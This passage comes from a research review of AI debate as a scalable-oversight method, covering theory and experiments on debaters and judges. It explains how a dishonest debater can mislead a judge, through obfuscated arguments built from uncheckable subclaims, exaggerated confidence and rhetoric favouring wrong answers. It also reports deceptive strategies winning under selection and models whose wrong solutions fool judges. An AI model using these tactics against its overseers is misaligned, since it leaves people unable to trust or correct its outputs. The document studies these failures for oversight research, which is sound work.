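### Where trained debaters and judges fall short

The theorem relies on assumptions that language models and their judges fail, or meet only in part:

- The judge never errs on the final step. Model judges do err, as their preferences for longer texts and for certain positions show. People have belief bias, a tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and leave open whether people reach it.
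- Every dispute narrows to something the judge can check. In most experiments the debaters make a few free-form speeches, and no rule forces them to narrow anything. In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues note, checking a solution can require deriving the answer independently, which is much harder than spotting a local slip.
- Both debaters play perfectly. No trained model does. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly perfect play would still be honest, but call this "far from a solid argument".
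- The debaters are equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play gives both sides the same weights, but proposing and criticising are different tasks, and a model may learn one faster than the other.
- The debaters know which side is right. Carro and colleagues point out that lying requires believing a claim to be false. A model that sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one.
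- Training finds the winning strategy. The theorem establishes only that one exists. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that has gone back to lying. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for this reason that learning should be central to research on such methods.

Rewarding only wins creates a further incentive to mislead, even when the judge is good. A debater who is losing faces no extra penalty for losing by more, so a wild claim with a small chance of success is worth making. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores, which would penalise a gamble that makes the expected result worse.

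### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* on debates about physics problems between human debaters, with human judges. They found several dishonest tactics and devised rules against most of them. One tactic was overconfidence. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the liar says 99.99%, the liar's figure looks better 98% of the time, so a reward for winning favours exaggeration. They addressed this with a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. They countered ambiguity with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued.

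They found no remedy for a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be composite but has never been factored. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and cites a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The liar says that it has none, picks a number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because someone who could always tell which half contained a factor could factor the number by repeated splitting.

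Suppose the liar claims that a range of numbers contains no factor, and the judge asks for more detail. The liar splits the range into smaller ones. After many splits, almost every range really does contain no factor, so a judge who checks one will almost certainly find the claim about it correct. The liar can also say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who says it has a flaw but can't find it.

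Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably see through this example, because proving that a number is composite is much easier than factoring it. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart, and describe how to construct them. The liar starts with the answer to defend and picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The liar asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only 1 in 1,024. The liar then almost certainly has some false premises to build on, but doesn't know which ones are false.

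A judge cannot distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. In the honest physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano counted around 30 claims before writing out half of the tree. The judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to favour the honest side, but someone who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims can be only 74% sure that all of them hold. An experienced physicist might find the dishonest argument's approach to the problem suspicious but be unable to justify that intuition to a layperson.

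They conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish far less than PSPACE. The judge can trust roughly what a debater could have written out as a complete proof for a randomised checker, a class known as MA. A longer argument is trustworthy only if it would take many errors to overturn it. This is a serious problem for persuasion training, because obfuscation needs no emotional appeals or invented quotations, and a model could learn it simply because it wins debates.

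### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write down every step of her argument. Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps and can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

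Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also cover questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because she expects 75% of people to find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. They prove that the honest side wins this version of debate at least 60% of the time, a rate that repeated debates can raise. They also require that small errors in the human answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion. This holds for an average opinion but not for whether an odd number of people said yes, since one mistaken answer would reverse that result.

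The required number of human judgements is constant but can be large. If an error in the human answers shifts the conclusion by at most the same amount, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step. The proof concerns how the workload grows, so a practical version might need far fewer samples. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead measures the judge's workload by the number of transcript bits the judge has to inspect.

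The method still assumes that a complete argument exists in terms people can check, that Alice can write it, and that Bob can go through all of it. Both debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions, and a persuasive debater would exploit those errors.

### Stating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

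*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns more the further off the estimate was.

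Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Alice will probably pick a true one and say correctly that his estimate was too low, but he was off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. Bob can't gain by doubting everything either, because Alice also earns reward when his estimates are inconsistent between levels or conflict with human judgement in the last round.

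The method's weakness is that Bob can also defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. Alice therefore needs an argument that tolerates small errors, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, overturning the claim that most do means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000, which would make the protocol impractical.

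If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat false claims on average, but Alice may be unable to win with true ones. She must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. The proven bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing it needs the true answers, so the proof does not show how he would learn it. Researchers have begun using reinforcement learning to test whether he can. Three of the co-authors found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem and corrected it by redefining stability.

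*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee for the same class of problems. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas in the earlier protocol the guarantee held only on average and Bob's strategy depended on Alice's. Alice now says which subclaims are true. Bob either wins by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, or picks a subclaim at random with probabilities he can calculate. If she falsely claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, she must misrepresent at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so one random pick catches her at least 25% of the time. If claims split into 99 subclaims at each of five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, yet Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance per debate of reaching a false one.

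Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. Such protocols therefore cannot handle delicate arguments unless researchers can assume more about how people judge. These theorems also do not apply to the free-form speeches in most experiments, where a debater can choose its tone and emphasis. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when a judge reaches a correct verdict from accurate statements, this does not control what else the judge takes from them, since framing affects how people interpret true evidence.

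### A simple model of rhetoric and evidence

The following model, an illustration with invented numbers, includes the rhetoric that the theorems leave out. The judge picks the correct side with probability

s(t + r₁ − r₂), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here, t is how strongly the evidence favours the correct side, and r₁ and r₂ are how persuasive the rhetoric is on the correct and wrong sides. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a bonus for the correct side. In the table, a lone advocate and a critic each defend the truth half the time.

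| Situation | t | r₁ and r₂ | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rhetoric of any strength | 1 | equal | 73% |
| Consultancy with a persuasive advocate | 1 | 2 for the advocate, 0 for the absent side | 61% |
| Only the critic becomes persuasive | 1 | 2 for the critic, 0 for the proposer | 61% |
| Correct side gains more | 1 | 2 and 1 | 88% |
| Wrong side gains more | 1 | 1 and 2 | 50% |
| Debaters bring out more evidence | 2 | equal | 88% |
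| Debaters distract from the evidence | 0.5 | equal | 62% |
| Judge starts out favouring the falsehood | −1 | equal | 27% |

Persuasion skill is harmless if both sides gain equally and the evidence keeps its influence. It helps if the correct side gains more, or if better debaters bring out more evidence. It does harm if the wrong side gains more, if rhetoric displaces the evidence or, when t is positive, if one side gains an advantage unrelated to who is right. The consultant wins 95% of the time when it is right and 73% of the time when it is wrong, so the judge is correct in 95% of the first cases and 27% of the second, an average of 61%. If the judge starts out favouring the falsehood, equal skill still leaves accuracy at 27%.

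The two cases of 61% differ when correct and incorrect proposals are not equally common. If 75% of proposals are correct, a persuasive proposer with no opponent raises judge accuracy to 78%, while a persuasive critic facing an unimproved proposer lowers it to 44%. With these values, a lone advocate's persuasiveness helps listeners only if the advocate is right more than about 68% of the time. A model could therefore gain r = 2 in evenly matched debates without any loss of judge accuracy, and then mislead people who use it after training without an opponent.

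Theory does not determine whether training raises r₁ and r₂ equally. Training may help the correct side more because it has better material, or the wrong side more because it needed rhetoric more to begin with. Experimenters can test this by assigning models answers to defend and comparing the rating gains on each side.

Experiments also have to show whether a trained debater persuades by using the evidence or by other means. Learning to quote the decisive passage raises t, while learning to sound certain raises only the debater's own r. Both help the debater win more often against an untrained opponent, so the win rate alone cannot distinguish them.

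## Experiments that select persuasive arguments without training

Researchers can use best-of-N selection to test, without training any model, whether more persuasive debaters help a judge find the truth. They keep the arguments a judge prefers and check whether the verdicts become more accurate. Most later experiments of this kind build on the one that Khan and colleagues ran between late 2023 and early 2024, using models that are now several generations old.

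### Story questions with a hidden text

In that experiment, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of each speech. A selecting model, which was not given the story, compared each version with a placeholder speech in which the opponent only asserted that it was right. The debater then used the version that made the selecting model most confident in the debater's side. In a second method, critique-and-refinement, a model that was given the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a selecting model picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its speech. Choosing among versions raised Elo ratings more than critique-and-refinement did, and for GPT-4-Turbo the gains stopped at about 16 versions.

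Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by combining four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. Higher-rated debaters had a larger truth advantage, meaning they gained more from being assigned the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo also judged more accurately when two copies of a higher-rated debater argued against each other. The researchers rated the debaters on one set of questions and measured judge accuracy on another, so reusing questions doesn't explain the relation between rating and accuracy.

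In consultancy, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped them mainly when they defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, which leaves more room for selection to improve arguments for false answers. Debaters start with the same imbalance, so the presence of an opponent probably explains why accuracy rose in debate.

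Part of the relation between persuasiveness and judge accuracy in debate reflects general ability. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and a model that understands the story better can both find better evidence and write better prose. The evidence seems to have mattered more. Higher-rated debaters used more quotations that matched the story word for word, and selection and revision both increased the number of these quotations. Judges became less accurate when debaters could not quote the story, and much more accurate when debaters could present only quotations, without any argument. The prose therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, even though more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts overall. Most real disputes lack a tool that verifies the evidence, so persuasion could do more harm there.

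The main results used GPT-4-Turbo both to select speeches and to judge debates. When an untuned version of GPT-4 selected the speeches instead, judge accuracy was lower and less strongly related to Elo. That comparison reused the old ratings, which may not fit speeches selected by a different model. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, when used as judges, were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

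People judged these debates more accurately than the models did. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the correct answers. Those 21 people were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate, compared with 48%, 54% and 76% for model judges. Letting people question the debaters made no difference. After non-interactive debates, people were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

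Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts for all 161 mistaken human verdicts. In 67% of the mistakes after debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the mistakes after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Better advocacy for the correct answer could therefore have prevented many of the debate errors.

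It is less clear that selection itself made people more accurate. Before the final test, the researchers ran several smaller human experiments, the first without any selection. Accuracy after non-interactive debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, and was 88% in the final test, which used the most heavily selected speeches. Questions, prompts and models also changed between experiments, which could hide a modest effect of selection. Accuracy was noticeably lower with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, but these differed from GPT-4-Turbo in ability as well as persuasiveness.

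### Tasks without a hidden text

Debate helped much less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Khan and colleagues tried it on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate did worse than the best method of prompting a single model on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help the weaker Claude 2 either.

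Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks. Unlike the 2026 experiment on training debaters, this Google DeepMind study did not train any. It used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets came with an article that the judge could not see. In five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same text as the debaters. The ninth included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges of different strengths.

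Judges reached more accurate verdicts after debate than after consultancy across the tasks, but they did not always do better than they did alone. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the five text datasets with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037, which would not be significant after correcting for testing four judges) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters.

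Kenton and colleagues also found that keeping the best of four arguments raised a debater's Elo rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because selection is meant to imitate training. Among the five debaters they compared, those with higher ratings led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed too little in rating or judge accuracy to show much of a relation between the two.

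Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy using only those of their existing transcripts in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The model's own choice was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. In consultancy, the model convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. Because most choices were right, overall judge accuracy was no higher than in consultancy. Debate still offers a better training signal if rewarding wrong answers does more damage than failing to reward right ones.

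A small replication on mathematics cast further doubt on the relation between Elo and accuracy, because more persuasive debaters did not lead to more accurate verdicts. Seven models debated 100 grade-school problems before four judges, with each problem paired with a false answer and a fabricated proof. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat an unaided judge.

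The ratings in that replication had little relation to mathematical ability. GPT-4o, one of the strongest of the seven models, came last with two judges and no higher than fifth with the others, while the much weaker Llama 2 13B came first with one. This may be because capable models argue poorly for false solutions. Khan and colleagues found that, on questions of this type, a model assigned the wrong answer often concedes or points out the errors in its own solution.

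### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth

These experiments all selected for winning, and none compared this with selecting for true verdicts. Reedi and colleagues made that comparison in October 2025 with a method they call DebateQD. It selects among strategies, which are short instructions to a debater such as "You use logical deduction to win debates". Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters debate, judge and write new strategies, while their weights stay fixed.

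The process starts with five strategies in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. It then repeats these steps for 20 generations:

1. The strategies meet in a tournament of debates about stories that the judge cannot see. Each pair debates four times, so that each strategy defends both answers and speaks both first and second.
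2. The judge's probabilities for the two answers determine the Elo ratings.
3. The lower-rated half of each family drops out, and the model writes replacements inspired by the survivors.

Selection happens within each family, so one successful style cannot take over. In the inept family, the better half drops out instead. This keeps the family's strategies bad and makes it possible to check that the ratings can detect bad strategies.

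When the objective is persuasion, a strategy's rating depends on whether it wins debates. When the objective is truth, strategies work in pairs, and a pair's rating depends on how often the judge reaches the correct answer. Both conditions use the same debate format, but they differ in more than the objective. The truth condition selects pairs instead of individual strategies, and the model that writes new strategies is asked for truth-seeking prompts instead of persuasive ones.

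Selecting for persuasion produced strategies that won more debates. Excluding the inept family, the evolved strategies had a mean rating of 544, compared with 412 for an equal number that a model wrote from the starting examples without selection. That gap corresponds to winning about 68% of debates. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the rationality family led for much of the time, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. A single late change of lead is weak evidence, but it does not support the hope that selecting for winning will favour honest argument.

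Reedi and colleagues' main claim is that the train-test gap, the difference between judge accuracy on the questions used for selection and on new ones, was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller when they selected for persuasion rather than truth. The table shows the persuasion gap minus the truth gap, in percentage points, calculated from their results, so negative numbers favour persuasion.

| Questions in each set | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
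|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −13.9 | −1.8 | −9.7 |
| 5 | −7.4 | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| 10 | −5.8 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| 100 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −3.2 |

Persuasion does better in 10 of the 12 conditions, but the headline figure comes from the smallest model, with three questions used for selection and three for testing. With 100 questions, the differences are small and vary in direction. The confidence intervals also appear to come from resampling the strategies rather than the questions. If so, they don't account for the chance of drawing three easy or hard questions.

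A small gap does not imply high accuracy, since a judge who guessed at random would have no gap. Selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it has little opportunity to overfit to them. Some gaps are negative, meaning that the judge did better on the new questions. For the largest model with three questions, the gap was −7.1 points under persuasion and 2.6 under truth. Reedi and colleagues count this as a win for persuasion, but a large negative gap probably means that the new questions were easier. Accuracy on new questions is a better basis for comparison, and they report that persuasion often matched or exceeded truth on this measure, even though it uses no labels.

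They also found a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions, and took this as evidence that optimising for persuasion leads to more truthful outcomes. They measured it with the smallest model on 10 questions, and included the family of strategies they had deliberately kept bad. Two copies of an incoherent strategy give the judge little useful information, so bad strategies will tend to have both low ratings and low accuracy.

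A cluster like that can create a high correlation by itself. Suppose one strategy in seven is inept, and the inept group averages five within-group standard deviations below the rest on both measures. The overall correlation would be 0.75 even if rating and accuracy were unrelated within both groups. At eight standard deviations, it would be 0.89. Rating and accuracy may still be related among the competent strategies, but measuring how strongly would require recalculating the correlation without the inept family.

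### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

With assigned answers, selection can change only how well a debater argues. Arcadia Alignment let the proposer write its own solutions, so that selection could also change how often it was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took both debating roles in the main experiment, with its reasoning mode switched off to save money. For each problem, the method works as follows:

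1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution. Its instructions forbid it to concede that a solution is correct.
3. In the longest version, the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. A weaker judge, usually Qwen 3.6 35B, reads each exchange and answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no".
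5. The calculation then runs backwards from the scores. It favours the rebuttals with the highest scores, then the critiques that leave the proposer with the lowest scores, and finally the solutions that do best against those critiques.
6. The share of correct solutions among those favoured in the last step is the proposal accuracy.

The strength of selection can vary at each step. If N items are ranked from worst to best, best-of-n selection picks the item with rank r with probability

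(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The ranking is reversed for the critic. The top-ranked of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being picked at random, 18% with best-of-10 and 33% with best-of-20. The experimenters can therefore calculate the effect of any amount of selection from the same pool. They also test each solution against actual critiques, whereas Khan and colleagues tested each speech against an empty placeholder.

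The experiment covered 28 problems from three benchmarks: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs from miniF2F-Lean, which a proof checker can verify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved each problem in some of its attempts, but in no more than 60% of them, which left room for improvement. The number of problems was small because the debater calls cost about $500 per problem.

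Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised proposal accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on LiveCodeBench, even as the proposer's win rate rose. On LiveCodeBench, selection exploited the judge without any training, because the model already wrote some wrong programs that the judge preferred to correct ones. Adding an ordinary critic reduced the problem on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F-Lean, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose. Adding rebuttals improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On miniF2F-Lean, rebuttals lowered accuracy but raised the win rate, which suggests that they persuaded the judge to accept wrong proofs.

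Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to proposal accuracy on any benchmark. The estimates are too noisy to exclude a modest benefit or harm, partly because strong selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques. The baseline is also hard to beat, because even without selection, a solution's score is an average over 50 ordinary critiques, which is much steadier than the single critique it might receive in training. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the study measured the two effects separately and found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest ones helped little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

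Adding a critic helped more than giving the proposer extra thinking time on every benchmark except miniF2F-Lean. The trends were similar on a second set of 30 problems, drawn at random from those the model sometimes solved, and in a LiveCodeBench test where the judge could reason before answering. Arcadia Alignment did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' instructions, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few problems.

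Selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, because these critiques more often contained an input on which the program fails. In one problem, the task was to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example it checked. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct after reading a weak critique with no counterexample, but a zero chance after reading a strong critique that gave one, a network whose centre has two neighbours.

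The formula does fail on that network. It gives 6 steps, but the correct average is 5: one step to reach a neighbour, one to return, and on average three more to reach the other neighbour. The strong critique gave the answer as 4. The weak critique used the same network but got 6, so it called the match an accident and still claimed, without a counterexample, that the formula was wrong. The selected critique therefore had a real counterexample but faulty arithmetic, and a judge who rewarded it for the counterexample would also be rewarding the error.

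### When a critic helps a weak judge

Adding a critic does not help every judge. Elasky and colleagues studied why with five pairs of debater and judge, using prompts without training the models or selecting among their arguments. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree with it. The baseline was a consultancy in which the proposer also chose its own answer, so it was not forced to defend one it believed to be false.

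In the table, the gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy. Macro-F1 weights correct and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among the correct verdicts that were reviewed. The Qwen and gpt-oss pairs worked on programming problems, and the Gemini and Claude pairs on visual logic puzzles.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
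|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B, Qwen 3.5 35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, Qwen 3 4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant. The first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, so it depends partly on their wording.

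Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited and failed in the other two. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, because it is larger for the small Qwen pair, which gained nothing, than for the large one.

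With only five pairs, other explanations could fit equally well. The two conditions also always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether each is necessary. Still, the gpt-oss judge usually checked solutions when only the proposer argued, but mostly stopped checking when a critic was present. This is worrying for debate training, because training debaters against a judge like that would reward critics for sounding right.

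Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that rebuttals helped on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. The rules for critics may explain the difference. A critic who must attack every solution will raise false objections to correct ones, which the proposer then needs a chance to answer, and there is less need for a reply when the critic is free to agree.

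### From selection to weight updates

Arcadia Alignment treat success under selection as a necessary but not sufficient condition for reinforcement learning to work with the same debate format. The condition is probably not strictly necessary. On one LiveCodeBench problem, selecting critiques did harm because even the strongest ones contained no working counterexample. Selection can only choose among critiques the model already writes, whereas training might teach it to find counterexamples. A failure under selection may therefore be due to the current critic's limitations rather than the debate format.

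Selection is more useful as an early warning. If a judge already prefers a model's wrong solutions, as on LiveCodeBench, training against that judge is likely to make such solutions more common. Earlier work on reward models found that, as the reward rises, accuracy follows a similar curve under selection and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning goes further along it. Arcadia Alignment therefore expect the slope of their curves to carry over to training better than the accuracy levels do, though they note that the correspondence is less clear with two players.

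Some questions require weight updates to answer. In these experiments the proposer faces critiques from a model that never changes, whereas in training each side would adapt to what the other had learned. Selection also leaves the model no better at the task. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and picking the judge's favourite from 50 attempts raises this to 60%. The model will still be right 30% of the time when it answers without selection. A developer wants to know whether rewarding debate wins can raise the 30% figure, and only training can show that.

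## Experiments that train models to defend an assigned answer

In the earliest experiments that trained language models to debate, researchers told the model which answer to defend, then measured whether it won more often and whether the judge reached more correct verdicts. They did not test whether the model's own answers improved.

### What assigned answers reveal and hide

A model with an assigned answer cannot raise its win rate by picking the correct answer more often, so any rise against fixed opponents must come from better arguments. In self-play, judge accuracy rises only if training helps the model argue for true answers more than for false ones, so the design also shows which side benefits more.

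The drawback of assigning answers is that the debates don't show what the model itself would have answered, so experimenters have to find that out separately. Arnesen and colleagues let their starting model pick which of two answers to defend, and it picked the correct one for 66% of questions, although they had not trained it to answer questions. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* identifies the same gap, noting that debate had made supervisors more accurate but that the goal is to train models that are more accurate themselves.

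Assigned answers also give the model practice at defending falsehoods. Each preference pair in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment compares two speeches for the same side, so half of the pairs train the model to prefer the more convincing of two defences of a false answer. A better judge would not change this, because one of the two speeches will still usually score higher. A model that chooses its own answer can respond to losing by switching to a true one, but a model assigned a false answer can only learn to argue for it better. When an audience member at the talk asked whether rewarding wins would encourage manipulation, the speaker replied that the opponent has to expose it and that judges can refuse to believe debaters who break agreed rules. Neither safeguard is present when someone later uses the model without an opponent.

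### An early attempt at Anthropic

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2023 with versions of Claude 2. Two debaters read a story the judge could not see, and each wrote one speech for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the speech the judge preferred and penalise the other by the same amount. That amount was proportional to how strongly the judge favoured the winner. They trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others.

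Training made the debaters more persuasive. Later versions had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, and best-of-N selection raised the ratings further. In a second run, the researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions, averaged over the same set of debaters, rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67% after the same training, so the improvement came from reading the arguments better.

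Judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The 4.6-point gain came from training the judge, with no sign that training the debaters had helped. Judge accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other. Although verdicts improved, Arnesen and colleagues therefore conclude that the experiment failed to show that debate training improves them.

### Training a small model to win

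Arnesen and colleagues repeated the attempt in 2024 with a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that could process an entire story of more than 10,000 tokens. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. People had written 564 of these, and the rest came from Khan and colleagues' strongest debater, which was GPT-4-Turbo with each speech selected as the best of 32 candidates. They mixed in ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

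Preference training came next. In each of two iterations, the current model debated 1,252 questions from both sides and produced 7,512 new pairs of speeches. Training then restarted from the imitation stage, using all the pairs collected so far.

Ordinary direct preference optimisation records only which speech in a pair was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge's average confidence in the debater's side is C₁ after one speech and C₂ after the other, the model should prefer the first with probability

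1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

The target is 80% when the confidences are 80% and 60%, but only 52% when they are 61% and 60%, so a difference that may be noise has little effect on the model. Two close variants of this method beat ordinary preference optimisation, with win rates of 71% and 67%, but both lost narrowly to the method itself.

The final model had an estimated win rate of 67% against the average debater in the sample and 82.5% against the version it started from. These rates come from debates among versions of the same model, so they do not show how it would do against a stronger model.

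Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers never trained the judge on their debaters' speeches or rewarded the debaters for accurate verdicts. The relation between skill and accuracy held both for questions the starting model had answered correctly (the "easier" ones below) and for those it had answered incorrectly. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over all versions of the models.

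| Protocol | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the 4-point gain, which probably overstates the certainty. They tested on 433 questions, so the gain amounts to about 17 questions. Even if exactly 17 verdicts had changed, all from wrong to right, a simple two-sided test on one verdict per question would give a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The reported test must therefore have included several debates per question or several versions of the model, and those results are not independent.

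The gain in accuracy is also small compared with the gain in persuasiveness. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, the correct side's advantage would have grown by 0.23 units on the Bradley-Terry scale, while the model's overall strength grew by about 1.5. If training had strengthened only the correct side, a gain of one unit would have raised accuracy from 75% to 89%. Most of what the model learned must therefore have helped it defend false answers almost as much as true ones.

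### Why the judge needed training

Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but this may have been partly due to the judge they used. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that this judge believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, and Arnesen and colleagues put the figure at over 90% for the strongest consultants.

Since consultants argue for the correct answer in only half the cases, a judge that agrees with 90% of them can be correct at most 60% of the time. Training that makes a consultant more convincing to this judge lowers that limit, so comparing debate with consultancy would partly measure how readily the judge agrees.

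Arnesen and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. About a tenth of the verdicts were wrong, but they included the person's stated confidence, from which the judge learned when to give less certain verdicts. The researchers also needed reliable probabilities for the training reward, but the original model's confidence clustered near 0% and 100%.

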